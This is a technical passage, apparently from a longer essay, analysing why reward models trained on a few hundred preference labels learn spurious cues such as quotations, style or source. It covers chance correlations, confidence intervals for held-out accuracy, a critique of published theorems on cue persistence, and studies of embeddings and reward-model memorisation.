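Without the cue (s = 0), the total is 3. The minimum is 1.18, at s = 0.68, so the maximum-margin solution puts a large weight on quotations even though it could fit every label without them. With 150 counterexamples, the minimum would be at s = 0. Real pairs share causal features, so fitting their labels without the cue takes a smaller total than in this example, but using the cue still lowers it.

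Nagarajan and colleagues give bounds for their easy tasks in general. Let q be the size of the weights needed to fit only the counterexamples through the causal features, divided by the size needed to fit all the data that way. For a cue with values +1 and −1,

1 − 2√q ≤ weight on the cue ≤ 1/q − 1.

As counterexamples disappear, q approaches 0 and the weight on the cue must be at least about 1. Reversing the cue on a new example then changes its lead by about 2, which is enough to turn a lead of 1 into a deficit of 1. When counterexamples are as hard to fit as the whole set, q is 1 and the upper bound is zero.

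Their other mechanism, statistical skew, comes from stopping training after a finite time, and it appears even when the maximum-margin solution ignores the cue. At the start of training every example has about the same loss, so the first update weights them equally. If the causal feature and the cue both take the values +1 and −1, and a share a of the examples agree with the cue, this update raises the causal weight by 1 and the cue's weight by 2a − 1, which is 0.9 at 95% agreement. Later updates correct the error, but they shrink as the loss falls. The ratio of the cue's contribution to the causal feature's therefore declines only as 1/ln t, where t is training time. Halving the ratio requires squaring the training time, for example from 1,000 steps to a million.

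To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues built image datasets with equal numbers of examples for and against a cue, then duplicated the agreeing examples until the ratio was 10 to 1. Duplication doesn't change the geometry of the data, but neural networks trained on the skewed sets relied more on the cue. These experiments used images rather than comparisons of texts, so they are weak evidence about the size of the effect in a reward model. But the argument about the first update also applies to a reward head trained with a heavy penalty on its weights. The penalty keeps the weights small, so they stay close to the direction of that update, and the cue's weight is nearly nine tenths of the causal feature's. This penalty suppresses thousands of faint chance cues but does little against a cue with only 15 counterexamples.

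### Rare kinds of pair

Some distinctions matter to the editor but appear in few pairs. Perhaps only 10 of the 300 pairs contain a summary that misstates a figure, and the editor rejects that summary each time. Any other difference between the rejected and chosen summaries that happens to run in the same direction in all 10 pairs predicts those labels just as well.

Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, calculate the probability that an irrelevant feature takes the same value in all n examples of a class by chance. For a feature with two equally likely values, the probability is 2^(1−n). The exponent is 1 − n because either value can be the shared one. Each additional example halves the probability, which is 1 in 512 for 10 examples. Among 4,096 independent features, about 8 would therefore take the same value in all 10 examples.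 It takes 13 examples to bring the expected number down to one.

This also explains why the head can so easily fit the 15 counterexamples to quotations. There is roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one irrelevant feature out of 4,096 orders all 15 correctly, and a combination of several features will do so far more often. The head can then fit every label by using quotations together with features that match the counterexamples by chance.

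Examples from outside the rare group can help expose a cue that predicts the labels by chance. Hackstein and Bender point out that an irrelevant feature will appear in about half of a large majority class, which shows that it does not distinguish the classes. Similarly, a feature that matched the editor's 10 pairs by chance may often appear on the losing side in the other 290. This works only if the feature varies in those other pairs. If the 10 pairs are the only ones about court rulings and the cue is a stock legal phrase, the other pairs cannot show that the phrase is irrelevant.

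Adding data from the majority also helps only up to a point. In a test on medical images, Hackstein and Bender fixed the rare class at 100 examples and took 90% of them from one hospital, which supplied only 10% of the common class. Adding common examples at first improved average accuracy across the four combinations of class and hospital. At 30 common examples for every rare one, accuracy dropped again because the imbalance interfered with training.

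### Pairs that share items

All the calculations so far assume that each pair is drawn independently. The pairs are not independent if a developer asks the editor to rank 40 summaries of one article and then lists every comparison the ranking implies. This method produces 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs in a few hours, more than twice the original dataset for the same effort.

These 780 labels contain much less information than 780 separate judgments. If the editor prefers A to B and B to C, the label for A and C follows. A complete ranking of 40 items is one of 40! possible orders, so it takes about 159 yes-or-no answers to specify, and the other labels are redundant. The difference between A and C is also the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C, so all 780 differences lie in at most 39 dimensions.

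The 780 comparisons are not in general position, and Häberle and Bölcskei prove that such dependence always reduces the number of separable labellings. If the labels were 780 independent coin flips, they would most likely contain cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which a linear head cannot reproduce. But if the 40 embeddings are linearly independent, then for any 40 scores there is a w that produces them. The head can therefore fit every possible ranking, including a random one, so a perfect fit shows only that the editor was consistent.

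Chance cues also depend on the number of items. Length and the use of quotations are properties of a summary, not of a pair, so their predictive power depends on how closely they happen to correlate with the ranking of the 40 summaries. Among 4,096 irrelevant properties, the strongest correlation with that ranking would be about 0.6. Using the number of pairs (n = 780) in the rule would give 0.15, which is far too low.

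The editor's 300 pairs avoid this if each pair consists of two new summaries of a different article. Most real datasets fall between the two designs, so their effective number of labels lies between the number of items and the number of pairs. Developers could easily report both numbers.

### The error in held-out accuracy

Chance cues fail on new pairs, so held-out accuracy should reveal their combined cost. With small test sets it does so only roughly. On the editor's 60 extra pairs it was 75% (45 correct). The usual standard error of an accuracy â measured on N independent pairs is

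√(â(1 − â)/N) = √(0.75 × 0.25/60) = 0.056.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or about 11 percentage points, so the true accuracy could reasonably be anywhere from 64% to 86%. The test would not reveal a shortcut that lowers the model's accuracy by 5 points. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way would take about 290 test pairs, nearly as many as the editor labelled for training.

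Even this interval is a little optimistic. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small tests with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either the Wilson interval, which always stays between 0 and 1, or a simple Bayesian interval. For 45 out of 60, the Wilson interval is 63% to 84%.

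The interval widens further when test pairs share source articles. Suppose the 60 test pairs come from only 12 articles, with five pairs each. If the model is more accurate on some articles than on others, its results on pairs from the same article will be correlated. Bowyer and colleagues describe a standard correction that adds these correlations to the variance. For equal groups of m pairs with a correlation of ρ within each group, it multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.25, the variance doubles, so the 60 pairs give only as much precision as 30 independent pairs, and the margin grows from 11 points to about 15. In their simulations, this correction also gave unreliable intervals when data were scarce, so it is best read as a rough warning of how much the interval can widen. If test pairs share summaries with the training set, the measured accuracy itself will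 be too high. Developers can prevent this by splitting the data by article before forming any pairs.

Small differences between reward models are even weaker evidence. Suppose the first model orders 45 of the 60 pairs correctly, a second orders 42, and they disagree on nine pairs. The first model is then right on six of those nine, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about half the time. Trying many settings on the same 60 pairs creates the best-of-p problem again. If 20 models all had a true accuracy of 75% and made independent errors, the best of them would score about 85% on average. Real variants of one model make similar errors, which reduces this inflation but doesn't remove it.

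The test set has few pairs that can show whether the model relies on a shortcut. If 95% of pairs agree with the quotation cue, 60 test pairs will contain about three counterexamples, and there is a 5% chance that they contain none. If a model orders all three correctly, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero. But the Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from 44% to 100%, so the model may do no better than chance on pairs where the quotation cue favors the worse summary.

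## Cues that more labels do not remove

Another 1,000 pairs from the editor's source would contain about 950 in which the summary with more quotations won and 50 where it lost. Chance correlations would mostly fade in a set that size, but quotations would predict the labels as well as before. This correlation is systematic, perhaps because the generator quotes more when the source article is good. With enough labels, a reward head could still learn what makes those summaries better and stop rewarding the quotations themselves.

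*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) argues that a reward model's head would keep rewarding spurious cues however many labels it had. The paper's theorem allows for exceptions, and its own premises describe one of them. Cues often persist, but for reasons the theorem doesn't identify, and those reasons determine whether more labels are worth buying.

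### Mean bias and leakage

Moya and colleagues analyse direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a generator on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In their linear setting it is the same logistic regression as for a reward head, apart from a constant β that equals 1 for the head. The argument has five premises:

- A fixed list of features describes each output, and the list splits into causal and spurious features.
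- Changing only the spurious features leaves human preferences unchanged.
- An output's score is a weighted sum of its features, with weights θ.
- Predicted leads are small enough to replace σ(z) with ½ + z/4. The error is below 0.02 for leads up to 1 and below 0.12 for leads up to 2.
- No feature is an exact weighted sum of the others across the pairs.

As before, Δ is the winner's features minus the loser's. Each pair pushes θ by an amount proportional to β[1 − σ(βθ·Δ)]Δ, which is roughly β[½ − βθ·Δ/4]Δ. Let μ be the average of Δ over all the pairs the source could produce, and let Σ be the matrix of average products of its entries. Training settles where the average push is zero:

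(β/2)μ − (β²/4)Σθ = 0, which gives Σθ = (2/β)μ.

The number of labels does not appear in this equation. Take one causal feature and one cue, scale both to an average square of 1, and call their average product ρ. The weight on the cue is then

θ_s = (2/β) × [μ_s − ρμ_c] / (1 − ρ²).

Moya and colleagues call the term with μ_s mean bias. Winners have more of the cue on average, so the cue helps predict who wins. The term with ρμ_c is leakage, which arises because the cue and the causal feature vary together, so changing the weight on one changes the best weight for the other. Moya and colleagues conclude that the cue "generically" gets some weight if either μ_s or ρ differs from zero. "Generically" excludes cases where the two terms cancel exactly, which make up a vanishing share of all possible values of μ and Σ.

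### Estimation error and shift error

To show what this weight costs, Moya and colleagues compare the trained head with the best possible head for the conditions in which people will use it. Let J(θ) be the average log-probability that weights θ give to the correct labels under those conditions. Write θ̂ for the weights from n training labels, θ_∞ for the weights from unlimited labels of the same kind, and θ* for the best weights for the new conditions. The shortfall splits into two parts:

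J(θ*) − J(θ̂) = [J(θ*) − J(θ_∞)] + [J(θ_∞) − J(θ̂)].

The second bracket, the estimation term, is with high probability below a bound roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of labels. By that measure, a head on a 4,096-number embedding needs about 123,000 labels to get as close to its limit as a head on ten features gets with 300. This overstates the labels needed, because most of an embedding's variation lies in far fewer than 4,096 directions.

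The first bracket is the shift term, and it does not depend on n. If the causal features behave as they did in training, the cue changes J by about (β/2)θ_s times the change in μ_s. The cue does no harm while its relation to quality stays the same. If the relation reverses, the cue lowers the better output's average lead by as much as it used to raise it. If the relation disappears, the cue still adds noise to every score.

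If a cue's weight θ_s is zero, the cue contributes nothing to the shift term, so the claim that more data cannot help is only as strong as the claim that θ_s is not zero.

### When the channels cancel

Consider a pair before anyone has judged it, and let D be the features of A minus those of B. Suppose the evaluator follows a Bradley-Terry model with true weights θ†, so that A wins with probability σ(θ†·D). Then Δ equals D if A wins and −D if B wins. For small leads, its average for this pair is

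[2σ(θ†·D) − 1]D ≈ ½(θ†·D)D.

Averaging over all pairs gives μ ≈ ½Σθ†. Substituting this into Σθ = (2/β)μ gives θ = θ†/β. The evaluator does not respond to spurious features (the second premise), so their entries in θ† are zero, and their fitted weights are zero too.

In the formula for one cue, μ_s now equals ρμ_c. With ρ = 0.7 and μ_c = 1, mean bias contributes 0.7/0.51 = 1.37 and leakage removes the same amount.

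The result does not depend on small leads. For any pair, the expected loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the evaluator's real probability. Setting βθ = θ† achieves this for every pair, and the fifth premise ensures that no other weights do equally well. Bombari and Mondelli proved a matching result for linear regression with a squared loss. If the labels depend only on the core features and there are enough examples to determine all the weights, regression without a penalty learns no spurious correlation on average.

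An evaluator who responds only to causal features produces a μ that cancels exactly. This would be a remarkable coincidence if μ and Σ could take any values independently, but μ comes from the evaluator's judgments. Moya and colleagues' theory needs only the statistics of the feature differences, not a Bradley-Terry evaluator, which they present as a strength. But this generality allows many values of μ that contradict their second premise. *Selective Tie Learning*, a follow-up by Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), again assumes that preferences depend only on core features. It argues that more comparisons cannot remove reliance on spurious cues because both channels depend only on the training distribution. That is true of any nonzero reliance, but the distribution can also fix the reliance at zero.

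### What the simulations measured

An appendix to the first paper tests the formula on three kinds of simulated data, which differ in where the labels come from. Each has five causal features, five spurious features and 10,000 pairs.

In one simulation, the evaluator rewards both kinds of feature, which are independent of each other. The trained model correctly gives weight to the spurious features, because the evaluator does. In another, the researchers draw Δ directly from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance C, without an evaluator. Such data are identical to the choices of a Bradley-Terry evaluator with weights 2C⁻¹μ, which also rewards the cues unless the spurious entries of 2C⁻¹μ happen to be zero. Neither simulation satisfies the second premise.

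The remaining simulation does satisfy it, since the evaluator responds only to causal features and the spurious ones are correlated with them. The weight on the spurious features rose too far, then drifted down but ended above the value the formula predicts. Moya and colleagues attribute the gap to leads too large for their approximation. Cancellation would also produce a rise followed by a decline, because the first updates follow μ and only later ones correct for the correlation. Training may instead have been too short. At the listed step size, an error along an independent feature of variance 1 takes about 3,200 steps to shrink by a factor of e. An error along the direction that separates a cue from a feature correlated with it at 0.75 would take about 12,800 steps, and the run lasted 15,000.

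A separate simulation is harder to reconcile with the derivation. Its labels again depend only on causal features, the correlation is 0.75, and training sets range from 200 to 50,000 pairs. When the researchers reversed the sign of the spurious features, accuracy levelled off just below 50% as the training set grew. The run included a tiny penalty and a cap on the total size of the weights, but neither seems able to explain the result. Even the heaviest penalty would give each cue at most 0.75 of the weight on the causal feature it accompanies, and a head with those weights would still order about 73% of the reversed pairs correctly by true value. Some other detail of the code must matter, and until someone identifies it, this run is poor evidence that cues survive when the labels and features are both sound.

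### An embedding that reads quality imperfectly

The derivation assumed that the features contain everything the evaluator responds to. Let c be the difference in quality between two summaries, with variance 1. Suppose the embedding contains only a noisy reading of it, c plus independent noise of variance 1. A cue with variance 1 has a correlation of 0.7 with c and none with the noise. The best linear prediction of c puts a weight a on the reading and b on the cue, where

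2a + 0.7b = 1

0.7a + b = 0.7.

The solution is a = 0.51/1.51 = 0.34 and b = 0.70/1.51 = 0.46. The cue gets more weight than the reading of quality, although the evaluator ignores the cue. If the features follow a bell curve, a reward head trained on the evaluator's choices weights the two features in the same ratio. Of the two channels, mean bias contributes 0.93 and leakage removes only 0.46, because the noise raises the average square of the reading from 1 to 2.

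More labels would only make the estimates of these weights more precise. How well the resulting head orders pairs by true quality depends on what happens to the cue.

| Correlation between cue and quality | Head with reading and cue | Head with the reading only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, as in training | 80% | 75% |
| 0 | 67% | 75% |
| −0.7 | 51% | 75% |

The cue improves accuracy by five points on pairs like those in training, so selecting models by held-out accuracy favours keeping it. When the correlation between the cue and the human judgments reverses, the same head is barely more accurate than chance.

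If the embedding's reading of the causal feature has noise of variance v, the cue gets weight b = 0.7v/(v + 0.51). This is 0.11 when v = 0.1 and approaches 0.7 as v grows, which is the weight the cue would get if the embedding left out the causal feature altogether. If accurate summaries also quote more, a reward model whose embedding captures style well and factual accuracy poorly would therefore keep using quotations as a shortcut, even with more labels.

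### Other reasons a cue can last

More labels also do not remove a cue that the evaluator responds to. If the editor slightly prefers summaries with quotations, even when the summaries are otherwise identical, θ† has a positive entry for quotations and the head converges to θ†. Moya and colleagues say that a spurious feature may influence annotators even though it should not guide the model, which is hard to reconcile with their second premise. The evaluator's preference may not explain the whole weight, however. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares stylistic biases in human choices with those of reward models trained on such choices, and concludes that the models often exaggerate the human biases.

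A reward model can also keep weight on a cue when people's errors don't follow the pattern that the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, warns that assuming the wrong relation between rewards and choices can bias the inferred rewards. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an extreme case with four answers. The first beats the second about half the time, and the second beats the fourth 98% of the time, yet the first beats the fourth only 13% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce these choices. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives one pair of answers a lower average score than the other pair, although comparisons between the pairs favour the lower-scored pair on average.

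A perfectly reliable editor can cause the same kind of trouble. Suppose one summary in each pair is better by either 1 or 3 points, equally often, and the editor always picks it. The better summary has more quotations in 75% of pairs, whatever the size of the gap. Moya and colleagues' formula with β = 1 then gives

5θ_c + θ_s = 4

θ_c + θ_s = 1,

so the weight is 0.75 on quality and 0.25 on quotations. The editor is equally sure about large and small gaps, but a score proportional to quality gives a smaller lead on the small ones, and the cue makes up part of the difference. An exact logistic fit without a penalty would never settle on these error-free labels, and the cue's share would shrink only slowly as training continued.

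*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a popular account by Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), assumes that labels never point the wrong way, to make the developer's task as easy as possible, and reports that spurious weights still survive. But error-free labels themselves depart from the Bradley-Terry model. This departure does not create spurious weights that more labels would fail to remove if the differences between outputs, D, are normally distributed. The average of D multiplied by any function of θ†·D is then a multiple of Σθ†, where θ† is the vector of true weights and Σ is the covariance of D, so a wrong noise model changes the size of the learned weights but not their direction.

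Strong regularisation is a fourth cause, even when the features fully capture quality and the evaluator ignores the cue. In ridge regression with a penalty λ per example and a correlation of 0.7 between the cue and the quality feature, the cue's weight divided by the quality feature's weight is 0.7λ/(λ + 0.51). This ratio is 0.46 when λ is 1 and approaches 0.7 as λ grows. More labels reduce the cue's weight if the developer keeps the total penalty fixed, because the penalty's share of the loss then falls, but not if the developer keeps the penalty per example fixed. The developer cannot remove the penalty at 300 labels, because Bombari and Mondelli's guarantee for unpenalised regression requires at least as many examples as features.

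Finally, the source of outputs may contain no counterexamples. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that should pick up large boxes. In every training comparison the large box is red and the small one is blue, so a reward model can reach zero error using colour alone. Moya and colleagues simulate a similar case with five items, in which a cue changes in exactly the same comparisons as one causal feature. Only the sum of the two weights affects the predictions, and training that starts from zero splits that sum equally between them. Repeating the comparisons a million times would not separate the cue from the causal feature. The theorem does not cover this case because it violates the fifth premise. Small projects may meet it often, since a developer with one source of outputs may never see one feature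 change without the other.

### The run from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs

Moya and colleagues also tested a small neural network whose inputs did not separate causal from spurious features. Each simulated output had a quality q drawn from a bell curve, and the evaluator's choices depended only on q. Instead of q, the network received a scrambled mixture of ten causal readings, ten spurious features that followed q with a correlation setting of 0.9, and one more number, which the researchers call the shortcut.

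When the network was trained on 2,000 pairs and tested on pairs in which the spurious features varied inversely with q, its accuracy was about 25%, and it stayed near that level as the training set grew to 128,000 pairs. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the network was following the spurious features even though the causal features favored the other answer.

The settings made the shortcut far more informative about q than the causal readings were. Each causal reading was q plus noise that varied as much as q. The shortcut was 6q plus noise with a standard deviation of only 0.15. A common measure of how much information a reading carries about q is its squared coefficient divided by the variance of its noise. By that measure, the shortcut carries 1,600 units and the ten causal readings together carry 10, assuming that their noise is independent. A network that predicts the evaluator's choices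 as well as possible will therefore rely almost entirely on the shortcut.

The experiment is a severe version of the noisy-reading example, with a neural network in place of a linear head. It gives good evidence that a cue can persist no matter how many labels are added when the causal features are hard to read, but little evidence about a cue that competes with a well-encoded causal feature. A more informative version would hold the cue fixed and reduce the noise in the causal readings step by step, to find the noise level at which extra labels begin to help.

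### Where a project with 300 labels stands

At 300 labels, estimation error is large. Moya and colleagues saw this in their neural-network run, where even their proposed remedy, training on ties, made little visible difference on the smallest datasets. A strong systematic cue is still present from the start, because a small dataset needs a heavy penalty, which keeps the weights close to μ, the direction of the first update. So the reward head may reward quotations at 300 labels, whether or not it would stop doing so at 30,000.

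The two possibilities diverge as labels accumulate. The table below uses ridge regression with a correlation of 0.7 and ignores sampling error. The total penalty is fixed and equals 1 per example at 300 labels. Each entry is the weight on the cue divided by the weight on quality or on the reading of quality.

| Labels | Embedding contains quality exactly | Embedding contains a noisy reading |
|---|---|---|
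| 75 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 300 | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| 3,000 | 0.11 | 1.26 |
| 30,000 | 0.01 | 1.36 |

As data accumulates, the head relies less on the cue if the reading is exact, but more if the reading is noisy. In the noisy case, a weaker penalty lets the head make fuller use of the best available predictor. The two trends already differ between 75 and 300 labels, so a developer can check for this without asking the editor for anything new.

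To test whether more labels would weaken the shortcut, the developer trains heads on many random subsets of 75 and 150 pairs, and on the full 300. For each head, the developer measures how much the score changes when a summary gains or loses quotations, and divides this by the usual spread of scores. The total penalty should stay constant, because retuning it at each size would mix its effect with that of the labels. If the ratio falls as the number of pairs grows, this suggests that further ordinary labels will weaken the shortcut. If it stays flat or rises, the cause may be a noisy embedding, an evaluator who likes quotations, or a source without counterexamples, and this test does not show which. The subsets also overlap, so their agreement makes the trend look more certain than it is.

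The usual learning curve, which plots held-out accuracy, is less helpful here. In the noisy-reading example, it would climb to 80% and level off, which looks like success. Accuracy on pairs where the cue favours the worse summary would reveal the problem, but the editor's 60 test pairs include only about three of these. Estimating that accuracy to within 10 points takes roughly 100 such pairs. Because they make up only 5% of the source, the editor would have to judge about 2,000 random pairs to find that many.

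The ordinary learning curve can show how much estimation error remains. If the error falls in proportion to 1/√n, unlimited labels would add about 2.4 times what the last doubling added. If it falls in proportion to 1/n, as the loss on unseen pairs of the same kind usually does near its limit, they would add about as much again. For example, if going from 150 to 300 pairs raised accuracy by three points, unlimited labels of the same kind would add about three to seven more. The model could gain all of those points and still rely on a shortcut.

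## What a pretrained embedding makes easy to learn

Many sets of 4,096 weights fit the editor's 300 labels equally well. The embedding largely determines which set training finds, because the penalty on large weights favours properties that change the embedding a lot. Some of these properties matter to the editor, and a reward head can learn them from surprisingly few labels. Others, such as wording and style, may only correlate with what the editor values.

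### Variance as a prior

A penalty on squared weights has the same effect as a prior that assumes, before any labels are seen, that each weight comes from a bell curve centred on zero. A property that barely changes the embedding needs a large weight to affect the score much, so it takes a lot of evidence to overcome the assumption that weights are small.

As the earlier ridge formula showed, the penalty shrinks the fit most along directions with little variance. Ignoring sampling error, a direction with variance v and no correlation with the others keeps this share of its true effect on the labels, where n is the number of labels and Λ the total penalty:

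nv / (nv + Λ).

A direction with a tenth of the variance therefore needs ten times as many labels to recover the same share of its effect. With Λ = 300, training on 300 labels recovers half of the effect when v = 1, but only 9% when v = 0.1.

Neural networks can produce gaps this large even between features they have learned equally well. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to output two independent properties of its input, one a simple linear function and the other a complicated nonlinear one. The network got both right on unseen inputs, but the simple property accounted for over 50% of the variance in the layer just before the output, and the complicated one for about 5%.

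This happens partly because networks tend to learn simple features first, and features learned early keep more variance. Training the network on the complicated property first narrowed the gap in variance. A network can also compute a nonlinear property in several ways that aren't equivalent, which spreads the property's variance over more directions. The original study, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), found that a feature's variance also depends on how common the feature is in the data.

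These experiments used small networks and artificial inputs, so the ratio of ten to one may not hold for a language model's embedding of a summary. It does show how much variance can matter. Take the earlier ridge example, in which the labels depend only on quality and a cue has a correlation of 0.7 with it. The embedding contains quality exactly, but now with variance v, while the cue has variance 1. If λ is the penalty per example, a typical change in the cue (one standard deviation) moves the score by

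0.7λ / [v(λ + 0.51)]

times as much as a typical change in quality. The table keeps the total penalty fixed, at 1 per example for 300 labels.

| Labels | Cue's effect relative to quality's, equal variance | The same, when quality has a tenth of the cue's variance |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.46 | 4.6 |
| 3,000 | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| 30,000 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

If the features follow a bell curve, the head in the last column orders 79% of ordinary pairs correctly at 300 labels, but only 31% of pairs in which the correlation has reversed. Three hundred labels are far too few to outweigh the prior, though more labels eventually would, because the embedding contains quality exactly.

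A developer could remove the cue's advantage by rescaling the embedding so that every direction has the same variance. But this would also scale up thousands of low-variance directions, and the head could then fit chance correlations that the penalty had suppressed. Without the prior that favours easy cues, a head could not learn anything from 300 labels.

### Good accuracy from few labels

Sun and colleagues tested embedding-based reward models on 500 to 10,000 preference pairs, with label error rates from about 5% to 45%. The models, which had fewer than 0.6 million weights, did well when labels were few or unreliable. They consistently beat reward models built on GPT-2, a small language model, and their results varied less between runs. They kept up with a larger language model tuned with LoRA on harmlessness data, but fell behind it on helpfulness data as the labels became more numerous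 and more accurate.

Another reward model supplied all the labels in these tests. This may favour embeddings, since one language model's judgments probably depend on features that other language models encode well, while a human editor's judgments may not.

Heads can work with even less of the embedding. In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. They selected 128 features more common in preferred answers and 128 more common in rejected ones. They measured how far each embedding pointed in the directions of these 256 features and trained a small head on the results. Each task had 1,000 labelled training examples.

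| Input to the head | Safety | Resistance to adversarial prompts | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full embedding | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| 256 selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |

The sparse head also matched or beat most of the LoRA-tuned reward models in the comparison, with under 1% as many trainable weights. But random directions did almost as well as selected ones, so information about safety and truthfulness must be spread widely through the embedding. That makes safety and truthfulness favourable cases, and one person's taste in summaries is probably harder to predict from the embedding.

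Liu and colleagues then used both kinds of head to filter new training pairs written by a generator. Generators trained on the pairs filtered by the sparse head scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher. Liu and colleagues suggest that the sparse features change less between the labelled data and the generator's own text. The gains are small, so they support this idea only weakly.

### Wording, style and source

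Developers mainly train and test general-purpose text embeddings on tasks such as finding passages about the same subject. Two texts can be close by that standard even if nobody would agree with both. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) tested whether closeness matches people's preferences, using 11 datasets from online deliberations in which people wrote opinions and rated other statements. Each test item consisted of a participant's own text and two statements, one of which the participant had rated higher. Four embedding models placed the higher-rated statement closer to the participant's text in 58% to 65% of items.

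The researchers then had a language model rewrite participants' texts in two ways, once keeping the opinion but changing the wording, and once keeping most of the wording but reversing the opinion. On 875 such items, the best of the four models chose the version with the same opinion 48.3% of the time, and the worst 6.3%. Blair and colleagues conclude that similarity had predicted people's ratings almost entirely because people who agree also tend to write alike.

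The embeddings did contain the opinions, though. For each topic, the researchers used participants' votes to train a linear map that reduced the frozen embedding to 20 numbers. The maps' accuracy averaged 77.6% on the natural items and 81.1% on the rewritten ones, although they had not been trained on any rewritten texts. With about 50 labelled items per topic, they beat an encoder that the researchers had fine-tuned for opinions in general, which scored 68.6%. Their accuracy levelled off by about 1,000 items.

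This is the best evidence here that a small labelled set can recover a weakly encoded property. However, that learning curve comes from natural items, so it doesn't show how many labels a map needs to stop following the wording. The maps could also compare each statement with something the participant had written, which the editor's reward head cannot do.

Differences between scoring methods were also harder to see on natural items. The linear maps scored a statement by its distance from the participant's text. Using an inner product instead barely changed accuracy on natural items (77.9%) but lowered it to 73.3% on rewritten ones. Replacing the linear map with a small neural network lowered accuracy to 73.5% on natural items and 66.5% on rewritten ones, which Blair and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

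The source of a text can be another strong cue. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained linear heads on a frozen image-and-text model. In one test, the training pairs ranked human captions above machine-generated captions for the same images. The head scored 36% on a benchmark of human preferences, worse than guessing. The two sets of captions differed in author, length and style as well as accuracy, and the head could have learned any of these differences.

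For their main method, Li and colleagues kept the human caption and changed a fact in it, such as the colour of a fence, so that author and style stayed the same. A developer who supplemented the editor's 300 labels with pairs that treat published summaries as better than machine-written ones would repeat the mistake of the first test.

### The same training data on different base models

When the labels contain little information about a property, the choice of base model can decide how the reward treats it. Li and colleagues trained heads on two sizes of the same base model, using the same pairs of captions. Two thirds of the pairs matched exactly in length, and in the rest the worse caption was about 5% shorter. One part of their benchmark turned out to measure mostly how a head responds to length. The head on the smaller model scored 99.8% there and the head on the larger one 18.7%, because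 their scores varied with length in opposite directions. When the researchers repeated a shorter version of the training with eight random seeds, the gap shrank, but the head on the smaller model still scored higher.

Base models also differ in the values their outputs favour. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma, two families of language models. The reward models scored single words as answers to questions about the best or worst thing ever. For the best thing, models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively high, while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The difference was medium-sized, and it also appeared in the word probabilities of the original pretrained models, before any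 preference training.

To rule out differences in training, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on both families with identical data and settings. They used two datasets, one with about 77,000 pairs, and found the difference between the families "surprisingly durable" as they varied the source and amount of data. One-word answers are very different from news summaries, and a preference for achievement over friendship is a spurious cue only if the editor doesn't share it. Still, 300 judgments of summaries would contain very little that could correct such a preference.

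### What reward models memorise

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) measured which pairs a reward model can predict only after training on them. It used about 57,900 pairs from PRISM and 137,000 from an English-language subset of Community Alignment.

For each dataset, they trained the same reward model on 25 different subsets. Each pair was in the training data for 20 of these runs and held out of the other five, and all pairs from one user stayed together. For every pair, they averaged the probability that the models gave to the human's choice. Write T for this average when the pair was in the training data and G for the average when it was held out. Counterfactual memorisation is then

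M = T − G.

A pair with T = 0.95 and G = 0.90 has an M of 0.05, so the models would usually have predicted it correctly without having seen it. If G is 0.30 instead, M is 0.65, and most of the models' accuracy on the pair comes from having seen it.

The reward models were language models with one billion parameters, tuned with LoRA for three passes through the data. One pass gave the best held-out accuracy, 65% on PRISM and 72% on Community Alignment. Training for longer lowered accuracy by two or three points but let the researchers study memorisation. They then described how the two answers in each pair differed, using 84 automatically measured features and the datasets' own records, and trained a small network to predict T, G and M from these descriptions. The network explained 33% to 63% of the variation.

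The first finding is that the strength of people's preference, which is high for easy pairs, predicted T well but G much less well. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, because an ideal reward model would memorise close or controversial comparisons and predict the easy ones from general rules. They suggest that the models were lowering the loss by increasing the score gap on pairs they already ordered correctly. On PRISM, the training loss included the strength of each preference, which may have caused part of the pattern. The pattern also appeared on Community Alignment, where users did not rate the strength of their preferences and the researchers estimated it from prompts that several users had answered.

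The answers in PRISM came from 21 language models, and the best predictor of memorisation was which language model had written each answer. The reward models favoured answers from the language models that people generally preferred. When a user preferred an answer from a less popular language model, predictions were much worse if the pair was held out, but only moderately worse if it was in the training data. The reward models seem to have learned a general ranking of the language models from their styles and memorised the exceptions. That ranking helps predict preferences for new pairs from the same 21 language models, but it gives little information about whether a particular answer is good.

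Community Alignment has only one writer, so this cue could not arise. In that dataset, pairs from users with at most a secondary education had high M because the models predicted these users' held-out choices poorly. The researchers found no difference in these users' English or the topics they discussed, but nearly all of them came from a second wave of recruitment that made up 13% of users. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models memorised this trait, although the models never received it directly and could only infer it from prompts and choices. A simpler possible explanation is that the models predicted these users poorly because the group was small and its preferences differed from the majority's.

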